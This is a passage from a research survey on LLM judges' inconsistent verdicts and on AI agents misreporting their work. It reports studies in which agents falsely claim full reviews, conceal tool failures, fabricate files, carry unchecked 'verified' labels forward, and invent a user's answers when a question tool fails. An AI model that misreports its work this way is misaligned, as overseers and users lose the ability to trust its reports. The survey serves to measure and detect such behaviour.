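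Mikhailov and colleagues found smaller and less consistent effects from asking for the rationale first. This order raised the average score for agreement with people by 1.4 points when the judge assessed all five criteria in one call, but lowered it by 1.5 points when each criterion had its own call. A team that adds a rationale field to an existing judge therefore needs to remeasure the judge's accuracy, even if the rationale is only for human readers.

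### Reasons that do not add up to the score

A judge that returns a number must convert its findings into points, and it can make a mistake in doing so even when the findings are right. In a hypothetical example, a judge grading a mathematics answer writes that the student divided by zero in the second step and that everything afterwards depends on it. The marking scheme gives no credit after such an error, but the judge awards seven points out of ten.

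*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 224 high-school students' answers to 14 problems. The prompt told each judge to compare the student's steps with a marking scheme and identify what was right and wrong before giving a score. Even so, no judge matched the expert's score exactly more than 38% of the time. The most accurate, Qwen 3.5 Plus, was at least two points off in 26.3% of cases, and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 48.7%. When a second person graded 50 of the answers, the two human scores were identical in 82% of cases and never differed by two points or more.

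A model classified the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was at least two points off, and experts reviewed and corrected the classifications.

| Main disagreement | Cases | Typical pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of an error | 26 (41%) | The judge gives partial credit for reasoning that is not there |
| Logical rigour | 20 (31%) | The judge is too lenient about gaps in the argument |
| Norms for showing work | 18 (28%) | Skipped steps or unusual formatting confuse the judge |

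The first two categories compare Gemini's score with the expert's. Cases where the judge names an error and still scores too generously would be expected to fall there, but the categories do not show how often this happened. They could also include cases where the judge overlooked a gap and gave full marks, which is wrong but consistent. A researcher could tell these cases apart using the step-by-step expert labels in Mao and colleagues' dataset. Suppose the expert marked a step as wrong, but the judge's total includes the points for it. If the judge's rationale also marks the step as wrong, the score contradicts the rationale. If the rationale marks it as right, the mistake is in the analysis.

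The judges did better on answers that language models had written in the style of students. Gemini 3 Pro was at least two points off on 12.8% of those, compared with 28.7% of the real students' answers. A developer who tests a judge only on model-written work may therefore overestimate how well it will grade people's work.

Zhang and colleagues provide more direct evidence that scores are harder to align with reasons. In seven of their eight settings, critiques supported a true-or-false verdict more often than a score from 0 to 10, even though the auditor allowed small differences in how a judge turned partial success into points. The scores still gave better results in training in 10 of 16 comparisons, probably because they distinguished between answers that a true-or-false verdict treated as equal.

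The smaller judge's critiques also supported its verdicts much less often when it assessed all the criteria in one call instead of one at a time. The larger judge showed no clear pattern.

### Scores that conflict with pairwise choices

Some pipelines ask a judge both to score several answers and to choose between pairs of them. The scores and choices can disagree, for example if the judge gives A an 8 and B a 7 but prefers B in a direct comparison. Some sets of choices can't match any scores. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, matching scores would have to put A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible.

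Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, introduced a measure of such incoherence that needs no correct answers. For each of 650 questions, a judge compares every pair among six candidate answers, once in each order, which gives 30 choices. The measure, called Weak Total Order Violation (TOV), is

TOV = the smallest number of choices one must change to make all of them fit a single ranking, with ties allowed

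In the example with A, B and C, TOV is 2 if the judge makes the same choices in both orders, because making the choices consistent requires reversing one pair in both orders. TOV is also the minimum number of choices that the judge's scores can contradict. Any set of scores produces a ranking, and by definition every ranking conflicts with at least TOV of the choices. If a judge's TOV on a question is 6, its scores must contradict at least 6 of its 30 choices.

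A second measure, Intra-Pair Instability, is the share of pairs where the judge's preference does not reverse when the two answers swap places. In a preliminary test on 1,120 pairs, this inconsistency affected 25.3% of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's choices and 76.2% of Llama 3 8B's. Stronger judges did better, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 still failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of difficult cases, where all six answers came from the same model.

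Human evaluators were inconsistent too. On complex tasks, they had an instability of 0.332 and an average TOV of 6.5, so any set of scores would have contradicted more than a fifth of their choices. Some conflict between scores and choices may only mean that the answers are about equally good, in which case a small score difference is not very reliable.

Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to judges changing their standards between pairs of answers to the same question. When judges first wrote their own criteria for a question, instability fell by 16.1% and TOV by 11.0%. But a judge can apply bad criteria consistently, so these figures do not measure accuracy.

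### One judgement and several output formats

A judge's verdict can change with the answer format even when the question and the material stay the same. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel et al., 2026) reports that Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked for a yes-or-no verdict on whether they were similar. A 3 is the middle of the scale, so the two answers don't strictly contradict each other, but a pipeline that treats 3 as a pass would accept the pair under one format and reject it under the other.

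Feldhus and colleagues looked for the cause inside five open-weight models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They prepared pairs of almost identical prompts with opposite correct ratings and traced which internal connections accounted for the difference in the output. They did this separately for ratings from 1 to 5 and for category labels such as yes and no. They call the components that mattered for both formats the latent evaluator, and those that mattered for only one made up a format-specific final stage. When Gemma-3-12B judged whether sentences were grammatical, 3 of the 17 attention heads they analysed mattered for both formats, 9 only for ratings and 5 only for labels.

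To test this account, researchers recorded the evaluator's activity while a model gave a top rating, then copied that activity into a run in which the same model would otherwise have answered "No". If the evaluator carries the judgement, the answer should change to "Yes". The table shows how often the answer changed for three of the models.

| Model | Sentence similarity | Whether one sentence follows from another |
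|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 99.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 50.0% | 3.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 96.8% | 0.7% |

The result for Qwen2.5-7B is strong evidence that the two formats share a judgement. The failures are harder to interpret. Feldhus and colleagues think that the final stage often does not accept the copied activity, particularly when it has to choose among three labels, but they acknowledge that the evaluator's activity might depend on the format in those cases. Their preferred explanation is supported by other tests in which they adjusted the activity along a single direction.

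The experiments compare ratings with labels and do not trace how a model writes a rationale. The rationale may draw on the same judgement as the ratings and labels but be produced by a separate process, so a one-word verdict could lose or distort something that the longer text preserves. If so, a judge that contradicts itself may still have a settled view. A developer could test for this without access to the model's internals by asking for the same judgement in two formats and sending the cases that disagree to a person.

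### Verdicts that software cannot read

Sometimes the rationale is clear but the pipeline cannot extract a verdict from it. In a pilot test for *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare two answers and reply with A, B or tie. Software that searched the free-text replies found no usable verdict in about 24% of cases. For the main experiments, Ayyagari used a schema that allowed only those three values.

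Truncation can cause such failures, and its effect depends on the order of the fields. If the rationale comes first, the judge may reach its output limit before giving a verdict. If the verdict comes first, the software receives it, but the rationale may break off before the important objection. Ayyagari's 24% covers every kind of parsing failure, not just truncated verdicts. In the truncation Ayyagari describes, a limit of 2,048 tokens cut off some of the longer answers before the judge saw them. A judge may then correctly object that an answer is incomplete, even though the pipeline cut it off and the model that wrote it was not at fault.

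How many verdicts a pipeline loses also depends on its parser. In Mikhailov and colleagues' basic test, only 76.9% of outputs followed the requested format exactly, but a more tolerant parser recovered 90.5% of the verdicts. It accepted variations such as "Response A" but did not infer a verdict from the reasons. The three weakest judges still produced a valid verdict only 63% to 74% of the time.

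If the pipeline stores a missing verdict as FAIL or as a tie, the status field contains a decision that the judge never made, and the rationale may well contradict it. A separate value such as "unreadable" avoids this. A schema prevents most missing verdicts, but its allowed values should include one for cases the judge cannot decide.

Even with a schema, a judge's verdict may change between runs. Ayyagari ran each judge ten times on the same material with the randomness setting at zero. On the Arena-Hard benchmark, Gemini 2.5 Pro's verdicts still had a flip rate of 4.9%, compared with 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5. If a pipeline gets the verdict in one call and the reasons in another, the second call may therefore reach the opposite conclusion. Putting both fields in the same output removes this source of contradictions, although the verdict could still change if the pipeline ran the judge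 again.

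## Coordinators that certify their own fixes and progress

A coordinator often reports on work it did or directed itself. It may report that a bug is fixed, that the last round made progress, or that a figure is verified, and other agents then build on that report. Three projects have checked such reports against the code, an outside measurement or a database.

### Ten announced fixes on a live platform

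*PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation* (Lei and Lei, 2026) audits AITRAP, a public platform on which 19 AI agents solve problems by adding steps to a shared tree of reasoning. A coordinating account called azone_god receives bug reports, proposes changes to the platform's code, checks them and broadcasts a PASS to all the agents. An agent told that a safeguard is active may drop its own precautions, so a false PASS could do damage elsewhere on the platform. Lei and Lei raise this risk but do not measure it.

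Between 31 August and 12 October 2026, the account sent 179 text announcements. Of these, 28 contained a PASS, a tick or a phrase such as "verification passed", and they covered 18 distinct items. Eight items were about how the system behaves, which nobody can confirm by reading source code. The other ten were claims that a particular file contained a particular change.

Lei and Lei applied three tests to these ten claims, using the code as it stood on 12 October.

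| Test | Claims that passed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The file's last modification is no earlier than the announcement | 7 of 10 (70%) | 34.8% to 93.3% |
| The file contains the safeguard at the stated place | 6 of 10 (60%) | 26.2% to 87.8% |
| The announcement names both a file and a safeguard, so someone else could look it up | 8 of 10 (80%) | 44.4% to 97.5% |

The first test does not reliably show whether a fix is real. The account announces a fix after making and checking it, so a correctly fixed file that nobody has edited since would have a timestamp from before the announcement and would fail. A file without the fix would pass if anyone had edited it after the announcement for another reason.

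The result that Lei and Lei stress combines the other two tests. Of the eight claims with enough detail to look up, four failed at the stated location (50%, with an interval from 15.7% to 84.3%). The two vaguer claims were both correct, so leaving them out raises the failure rate from 40% to 50%. The ten claims are all the code claims the account made in those six weeks, so four failures is a complete count for that period. The intervals matter only for predicting how other announcements would fare, and they are too wide to help much with that.

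### What the four failures were

| Fix | Location in the announcement | Where the code was |
|---|---|---|
| I10 | mention_service.py | admin.py |
| S5 | webhook_delivery.py | webhook_probe.py |
| I1 | database.py | a file called database.py in a directory outside the search |
| S4 | config.py | config.py and admin.py |

For I10 and S5, the safeguard exists but in a different file from the one announced. Lei and Lei point out that the coordinator may have put the fix in the wrong file, or put it in the right file and written down the wrong name. The S5 safeguard may also have been in the announced file at first and moved later, since someone changed that file after the announcement. That is unlikely for I10, because its announced file had not changed since before the announcement. The history of code changes could probably settle both cases, but the audit did not use it.

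I1 concerns write-ahead logging, a setting that makes a database record each change in a log before applying it to the main file. The announcement named database.py, and a file with that name contains the setting, but it is in a directory that Lei and Lei's search did not cover. The announcement was ambiguous because it gave no directory, but the failure is due at least as much to the search.

S4 was recorded as a failure, even though the code for its safeguard, a secret administrator key, is in config.py, where the announcement said it was. Lei and Lei label the failure "not reproducible" and conclude that it must come from an unwritten rule. S4 arguably should not count as a failure, which would leave three failures among the eight detailed claims, or two if I1 is also excluded.

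None of the four is an example of the fixes that the paper's abstract suggests may not exist anywhere. Lei and Lei report finding 8 of the 10 safeguards somewhere in the code, and they later located the other two, I1 and S4. This is much stronger evidence that the announcements give unreliable locations than that the fixes were imaginary.

The audit doesn't show that every PASS was true, because it searched for patterns in the code without running it, so a safeguard could be present and still not work. The code in admin.py could also be older than the announcement and unrelated to it. The announcements may have been mostly right about whether the platform had a certain safeguard, but a developer who later had to change that safeguard would have opened the wrong file.

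### Who wrote the announcements

Lei and Lei, who checked their own system, describe two of their accounts as based on language models but azone_god as "operated by the human author". The ten claims may therefore be a person's notes on their own repairs, perhaps written with a model's help, so the audit is weak evidence about how often models misreport fixes.

*Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy* (Lei and Lei, 2026), a later paper on the same platform, gives another reason to doubt that the problem is specific to models. It describes a change on 21 October that raised the credits for two kinds of contribution from 10 to 40 and from 10 to 50. Five days later, the platform's public rules still listed 10 for both. Software documentation has often lagged behind the code, whoever wrote it. The paper's first author discloses having created AITRAP and calls this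 a structural conflict of interest.

### An agent that claimed progress every time

Progress towards an open-ended goal is harder to check than whether a fix is in a file. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent edit a small website to get more visitors to sign up. In each cycle, the agent made a change and explained it, and a gate decided whether to deploy the change or restore the previous version. They compared three gates, each tested in three runs of six cycles, for 54 cycles in total.

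The outside measure was a program that simulated visitors. It calculated how many people in a fixed group would sign up, based on four features of the site: whether it had a clear sign-up prompt, page size, number of steps and text length. It used the same random numbers throughout a run, so a change in the count could not be due to a different draw of visitors. The simulator ran on a separate network, and before each run the researchers confirmed that the agent could not fetch a secret text string from it.

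The agent claimed in all 54 cycles that its change would raise sign-ups, but in 30 of them (56%) sign-ups stayed the same or fell. Because the claim never varied, it can't help a gate tell good changes from bad ones, and its kappa with the measured result is 0. A gate that relies on the claim must accept every change, so its error rate equals the agent's rate of unhelpful changes.

The counts in the table follow from the published percentages. The sign-up figures are averages over three runs, which started from about 33.

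| What the gate relied on | Changes accepted | Accepted changes that didn't help | Real improvements rejected | Highest sign-ups reached | Sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's claim | 18 of 18 | 10 (56%) | 0 of 8 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A judge that read the files | 9 of 18 | 4 (44%) | 3 of 8 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The simulator's count | 8 of 18 | 0 | 0 of 8 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

Only the first two rows are informative. The last row has no errors because its gate accepted a change only if the simulator's count rose, which was also the definition of an improvement.

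In one run with the first gate, every cycle counted as progress even though the last three made the site worse. The agent began by removing two steps before the sign-up form, which raised sign-ups from 33 to 47. A clearer landing page raised them to 95, and removing a verification step raised them to 104. The agent then added praise from other users (down 6), an email box on the landing page (down 1) and a named testimonial (down 6). The log recorded six improvements, but the site finished at 91 sign-ups. A developer who tested the claims on the first few cycles would have found them reliable, because the site still had obvious faults to fix.

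The agent had no access to the count when it made the change, so its claim was a forecast. A wrong forecast becomes a misreport only when the loop stores it as "improved", as if someone had measured the result. Similarly, if the lead agent in a coordinator like Magentic-One reported progress in every round, a stalled team would get a new plan only if that agent noticed that the team was repeating itself.

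### Judges that could not see the result

The second gate was a stronger model than the agent. It read its own past verdicts, the complete files, the latest changes and the agent's summary, but not the simulator's results. It was prompted to reject by default and warned that decorative additions can make a page heavier and reduce sign-ups.

The judge accepted half as many changes as the first gate, and 5 of its 9 acceptances were real improvements, a positive predictive value of 56%, compared with 44% for accepting every change. With so few cycles, the difference could easily be due to chance.

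The judge's reasons were sensible by the usual standards of web design. It accepted a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean change that would make signing up easier, but sign-ups fell by 23. It rejected two rewrites because it suspected broken links, although they raised sign-ups by 15 and 16. It also rejected a third improvement, the removal of a verification step, saying this would only add unverified accounts. Many site owners would agree with the judge about that change. The simulator counted it as progress because it measures only sign-ups, so an outside measure can also approve the wrong things if it is too narrow.

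Park and Choi also tested the judge on a task in which everything it needed was in the files. The page had to meet five visible requirements, such as having an email field, exactly three steps and between 40 and 80 words of text. The judge made no errors, accepting every change that met another requirement and rejecting the rest. In an earlier version of the test, which cut off part of the judge's input, 17% of the changes it accepted had not helped. The agent's own claims were no more reliable than before, since half of the changes accepted on its word added nothing. The agent had kept polishing the text after the page met all five requirements.

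The comparison suggests that the judge failed on the first task because it lacked information, not ability. A better model might predict visitors' behaviour more accurately, but it would still be predicting. Another test supports the importance of the information available to the gate. When the agent received only the third gate's decision on each change, without the simulator's numbers, the final average was 110.0, close to the 113.0 reached with them.

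The size of these effects depends on how the researchers set the simulator's four weights. If user reviews had counted in a page's favour, some of the judge's mistakes would have been correct. The study is a pilot with one agent model and three runs per gate. Its draft plan counted only changes with no effect as false progress. All three gates would have scored zero by that definition, because every unhelpful change they accepted on the sign-up task made things worse. Park and Choi disclose that they widened the definition to include harmful changes. The wider definition makes more sense, but they adopted it after the draft registration.

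The idea for the study came from a consumer web service where a director agent and a worker agent had run in a loop for about six weeks. The loop accepted all 57 of the cycles it evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. It accepted any cycle that produced a new way of analysing the problem, and even noticing that nothing had improved could count. The acceptances may well have been accurate by that rule, and the mistake was to read "accepted" as "the service is growing". When an outside check began to require results, the agents turned from analysis to releasing changes. This was a single deployment with no comparison, so it can't show that the check caused the change.

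### A "verified" label that outlived the checking

In the website study, one agent judged its own latest change. A label can also pass through many agents, each treating it as the previous agent's finding. Failure-First, an AI safety research project, published an account of how this happened in its own records. Its only human member is its founder, Adrian Wedd. According to its team page, the other members are roles filled by sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each session reads a shared status file when it starts, updates it at the end and hands over to the next.

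A second shared file held the project's official figures, with a "Last verified" date at the top. Two of the figures showed how many test results a language model had graded.

| | Shared file | Database |
|---|---|---|
| Graded results | 17,311 | 10,944 |
| Ungraded results | 220 | 6,342 |

Failure-First's *Verification Hallucination in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026), a policy brief from March 2026, explains that the project reconstructed the chain from the version history of the two files:

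1. A session queried the database and wrote down a count. The project has not established which session this was.
2. Later sessions updated the files and added phrases such as "verified against DB". At least one had only compared the two files with each other. They matched because one had supplied the figures for the other.
3. Sessions moved the "Last verified" date forward but left the number unchanged and did not query the database. The figure therefore looked fresher with every handover.
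4. A person queried the live database and found the error.

The label "verified" survived because it had no fixed meaning. In the first step, it could have meant that a session had queried the database, in the second that two documents agreed, and in the third that someone had recently edited the file. The project's agents are now supposed to say whether they queried the database or read the figure in the file. That would keep the two meanings apart, provided the agents report accurately.

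The file's two numbers add up to 17,531 and the database's to 17,286, a difference of only 1.4%. Almost all of the error is therefore in the share of results counted as graded, which was about 99% in the file but 63% in the database. The original mistake may have been an early query that counted results with any kind of grade, including those not graded by a language model. The project calls the figures hallucinated and says that no single faulty query explains the failure. But without knowing which session produced the number, it is hard to rule out that the error began with a faulty query. In either case, the later sessions' claims to have checked the number would be misreports.

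Failure-First blames the incentives in its workflow, where checking a number already on file looks redundant. This is plausible, but the project did not test it, for example by giving some sessions different instructions. It quotes the instruction "If a deterministic path exists, do not explore" as one cause, but a database query is a deterministic path, so an agent could just as well have read the instruction as a reason to run one.

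All of this comes from one project's report about itself, and the policy brief describes its findings as only "directionally indicative". The brief credits the project's Policy and Standards Lead, which the team page lists as one of the AI roles. The workflow that made the error therefore appears to have written the account of it, although Wedd reviews what the project publishes. The project also sells related services. Still, it has little to gain from inventing an error that makes its evaluation work look much less complete than it had claimed.

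### The same kind of chain in an experiment

In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) tested what happens when agents pass on a claim that nobody can check. They took claims from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, that its annotators had marked as having too little evidence either way. Each of five agents in sequence had to write a "verified summary" for the next, although none received new evidence. The task therefore called each summary "verified" regardless of what the agent did.

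In one version, each agent saw only the previous agent's text. In the other, it also received a record of the claim's support status, source, evidence and history. The table shows the share of summaries that still made the original claim, according to a small entailment model.

| | Same model at every stage | Five different models |
|---|---|---|
| Text only, after the first agent | 74.7% | 93.5% |
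| Text only, after the fifth agent | 62.7% | 31.3% |
| With the record, after the fifth agent | 97.0% | 95.7% |

In the mixed chain without records, 20.7% of the final summaries contradicted the original claim, even though every agent was asked to write a verified summary. Much of the loss happened at the fourth stage, where the share of unchanged claims fell from 79.3% to 41.6%. Cao and Dou tested the models in only one order, so the cause could be the fourth model, Mistral 7B, or the text it received. All five models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

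The errors at Failure-First were different. Its agents copied a number exactly, but the label beside it was false. Prose changes more easily because each agent rewrites it, so a reader may notice that two versions differ. Readers don't get that warning when a wrong number is copied unchanged.

Attaching a record clearly helped, but Cao and Dou did not test its parts separately. The record also replaced free text with a form that had a separate field for the claim, and this alone may have encouraged the agents to copy the claim instead of rewriting it. The record helps later readers by keeping the note about missing evidence with the claim, but it does not make the claim more accurate.

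That note did not always survive. At the fourth stage of the mixed chain, only 64.6% of outputs kept the whole record intact, compared with 99.9% at the fifth. The test compares each agent's output with the record that agent received, not with the original, so the higher figure doesn't show that lost information was restored. An agent that faithfully copies a false label it received passes, as would a Failure-First session that copied 17,311 along with its "verified" label.

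## Final reports on work done by other agents

When a coordinator hands part of a job to subagents, which are agents that it starts and instructs, it writes the final report from what they send back. A line such as "all files reviewed" then describes reading that the coordinator did not do. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduced the benchmark OverclaimBench in September 2026. It comes closest to measuring whether such lines are true, because it records what both the main agent and its subagents opened.

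### A report and a list of unread files

Twelve models each had five reviewing jobs, with 100 to 519 files per job. The jobs were to audit a billing service, review a cloud configuration, decide whether a software release should go ahead, check 240 mathematical proofs and turn a team's backlog into a work plan. Each model did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs involving code, leaving 1,140 runs. Each job's files fit in every proprietary model's context window, and the agents were asked in the prompt to report how they had scoped the review.

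The researchers used code to measure coverage. They listed the lines that occur in only one file and counted a file as touched if a tool returned at least one of that file's unique lines to an agent. The file's name alone did not count. For each incomplete review, a judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared the agent's report with the list of untouched files.

| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews |
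|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | |
| Missed files and disclosed it | 152 | 19.6% |
| Missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 27.5% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% |

In 67.9% of runs, at least one file was left unread, and 80.4% of those runs produced a misleading report. The rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The study doesn't report how many of the 366 complete reviews claimed to be complete. Even if all of them did, only 366 of 775 claims of full review (47%) would be true.

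A good one-page brief may not require reading every file, but an agent that skips files can still be honest about what it read. In one release check, Opus 5 reported that it had read about 100 of the 221 files in full and searched the rest for particular faults, and the judge counted this as disclosure.

The measure is also lenient, because it counts a whole file as read if the agent saw one line of it. GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs and checked their steps. OverclaimBench counts this as a complete review, although the agent had seen only 57% of the lines.

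The researchers collected eight verdicts from the judge for every incomplete run to check how stable its verdicts were. All eight agreed in 91.1% of these runs, and most disagreements were about whether a report made a false claim or only failed to mention the missed files. A consistent bias would produce just as much agreement, but the judge's task was fairly easy because code had already established which files the agent missed.

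### False claims and silent gaps

In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened a single proof and falsely reported that it had read all 240 in full. GPT-5.6-terra reported in a release check that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but it did not mention that it had not opened 85 of them. Checking each sentence of that report against the record would find no error.

Comparisons between models depend heavily on whether failing to mention an incomplete review counts as misreporting. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a full review in 9.8% of its incomplete runs, compared with 59.0% for Opus 5. But Grok didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%, while Opus never left it out. Counting both, Grok's rate is 75.6% and Opus's is still 59.0%. A required "all files reviewed" field would make agents say whether they had reviewed everything, but OverclaimBench doesn't test whether agents like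 Grok would then write "false" or "true".

Each job also contained one to four planted defects. Agents that touched every file missed 32.4% of them, agents that skipped files without mentioning it missed 42.0%, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2%.

Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%, partly because many of the admissions came from the proof review, where the errors were hard to find. Falsely claiming a complete review therefore doesn't cause the misses. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. The false claim does harm afterwards, because it leaves the reader with no reason to check the remaining files.

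An agent can also read a file without properly reviewing it, and a log of opened files wouldn't reveal the problem. The researchers gave a model a single faulty proof and asked it to sign off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the wrong step in its correct form without noting the change. It also claimed that every step was justified, though the faulty step was the only one without a justification.

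### When subagents do the reading

In the main test, agents chose whether to delegate. Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of 100 runs, and several models never did. Because that choice varied with the job, the researchers ran a separate experiment with three Claude models and three GPT-5.6 models. In 600 runs, the prompt required the agent to give substantial parts of the work to subagents and combine their findings itself. In another 600, the agent had to do all the work alone.

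The agents' command-line tools store subagent sessions differently, so the test software first collected those records, then added each subagent's file-reading calls and the text they returned to the run's transcript. A file counted as touched if any agent had seen one of its unique lines, and it counted only once even if several agents had read it. The software captured at least one subagent session in each of the 600 delegated runs and found no subagents in the 600 solo runs.

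Delegation improved the reviews. The average share of files touched rose from 86.9% to 97.3%, the share of lines read from 67.0% to 87.3%, and the share of planted defects reported from 49.9% to 69.6%. The counts below were calculated from the published percentages.

| Outcome | Working alone | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 258 | 405 |
| Missed files and disclosed it | 66 | 12 |
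| Missed files and did not mention it | 69 | 85 |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 207 | 98 |
| Total | 600 | 600 |

When agents delegated instead of working alone, the share of incomplete reviews with a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But incomplete reviews became much rarer, so the number of misleading reports fell from 276 to 183, or from 46% of all runs to about 31%. Claims of full review also became more trustworthy. At most 55% were true when agents worked alone, compared with at most 81% when they delegated.

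Those totals favour delegating to subagents. But the agent didn't report its own gaps in 93.8% of incomplete delegated reviews (183 of 195), which matters to anyone who relies on it to do so.

The higher rate doesn't prove that delegating makes an agent less candid. Delegating may have helped agents finish many of the reviews whose gaps they would otherwise have admitted, leaving a different set of incomplete reviews to compare. Sonnet 5 was the only model with more misleading reports after delegating. Its false claims fell from 45 to 34, but its silent gaps rose from 0 to 14. Opus 5 left only six delegated reviews incomplete, too few for a useful rate.

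The merged transcript can show that a claim is false, but the published categories don't identify which agent introduced the error. Suppose a coordinator divides 100 files among four subagents, one of which opens only 20 of its 25. If that subagent reports reading all 25, the coordinator may repeat the false statement in good faith. If the subagent lists the five files it skipped and the coordinator omits that list from the final report, the coordinator is responsible. Or the coordinator might have assigned only 80 of the files, in which case its own instructions contradict the final report.

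OverclaimBench would give all of these outcomes the same label if the final report claimed that the agents had read all 100 files. The paper defines an overclaim as contradicting evidence in the agent's own context, but when a subagent misreports its reading, the evidence may be only in the subagent's context. The paper also cites Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, which acknowledges that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them. A researcher could find out how often this happens by comparing each subagent's message with that subagent's log, and then comparing the final report with those messages.

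### Success reported after a tool has failed

A subagent might send back a false report because it could not do the work. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested this with 200 tasks that single agents could not complete as instructed. The researchers disabled tools or supplied the wrong material, then had GPT-5 judge whether the final answer disclosed the problem. The table gives averages for 11 models.

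| What went wrong | What the agent did | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool was broken | Answered without disclosing the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacked the needed information | Answered without disclosing the gap | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% |
| There was no tool to download a file | Did not report the failed download | 72.0% |
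| The file to download did not exist | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% |

In the two download tasks, agents also created a fake version of the file in 22.3% and 45.0% of cases. The researchers did not count files that contained any hint that they were synthetic.

The models are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are of limited use for judging current ones. The rates also varied widely, both between models and between kinds of failure. With a broken reading tool, GPT-4.1 hid the failure in 27.5% of cases and Kimi K2 in 97.5%. GPT-5 always disclosed the problem when the file did not exist, but failed to do so in 72.5% of cases when the download tool was missing.

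The result most relevant to status fields is that undisclosed failures were less common without a strict answer format. Many tasks required the agent to pick one of several options or return only a Python dictionary (a set of named values, much like JSON). When the researchers removed this requirement, the rate of undisclosed failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from 95.0% to 72.5% for Kimi K2 and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A coordinator that accepts only a fixed format from its subagents may therefore get more false answers unless that format has a place to report failure.

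Telling the agents not to guess and to report any problem also helped. Rates for the same three models fell to between 25% and 50%, which is still far too high for a pipeline with no other check.

### Overselling in real coding sessions

Outside a benchmark, most tools work and many jobs are small. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research organisation Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 real coding sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions, and the rest from Transluce's own work. A judge model flagged a session as overselling if the agent's messages would make a reasonable user believe that the work was materially better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supported.

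The judge marked overselling as severe if it was flagrant, such as an invented test result, or had serious consequences, such as untested code going live. A second model then argued against each severe verdict and could overturn it.

In some of the severe cases, agents claimed that a review had passed before it was complete, or made up a human's approval. Transluce also describes a coordinator that noticed a subagent had failed, made the changes itself and marked the work as a success. The study does not give a separate rate for false claims about review agents. Such claims require a review process to misreport, and many of the sessions had none.

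Another case closely resembles a false consensus field. An agent had to ask a user to choose between design options, but the question tool was broken and returned 16 empty answers. The agent recorded a specific choice for each and saved these choices as the user's decisions in a file that later agents would treat as settled. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

The rates in this study look much lower than OverclaimBench's, but the two measure different things.

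| What the rate covers | Rate |
|---|---|
| OverclaimBench: misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.4% |
| OverclaimBench: misleading reports among all reviews | 54.6% |
| SWE-chat: sessions with any overselling | 34.7% |
| SWE-chat: sessions with severe overselling | 1.8% |
| Transluce's own sessions: any overselling | 5.7% |
| Transluce's own sessions: severe overselling | 0.1% |

The 80.4% excludes complete reviews, while the 1.8% is a share of all the sessions judged and excludes everything below the severity threshold. Comparing all runs with all sessions, at any severity, narrows the gap to 54.6% against 34.7%. (Transluce's summary figure of around 2% applies to SWE-chat. For both sets together, the rate of severe overselling is about 1%.)

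Differences between the tasks could easily account for the rest. OverclaimBench uses large, interconnected file collections partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports. A real coding session may be a quick fix with little to exaggerate. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) tested 14 agent setups on small repositories where each task had a tempting shortcut. Most setups had no runs out of 12 in which they both took the shortcut and reported the job as done, although that result is still compatible with a true rate of about one in five.

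The method of detection also affects which misreports a study finds. Transluce found silent omissions difficult to catch because the judge had to search a whole transcript for something the agent had not done. OverclaimBench gave its judge a list of the missing files. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* cautions that finding cases through user complaints favours the discrepancies people noticed.

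### Reports that mention one action in eleven

Even an accurate report leaves out most of the work. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compares final reports with logs of the agents' actions in 5,115 SWE-chat sessions. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions.

That figure depends heavily on the counting method. The typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. Each claim could match at most one action, so such a report could score no higher than 6.8%, however informative it was. The claim "I read all 40 configuration files" would count as mentioning one action and leaving out 39. The result shows that reports are short compared with logs, but not that they leave out anything a reader needs.

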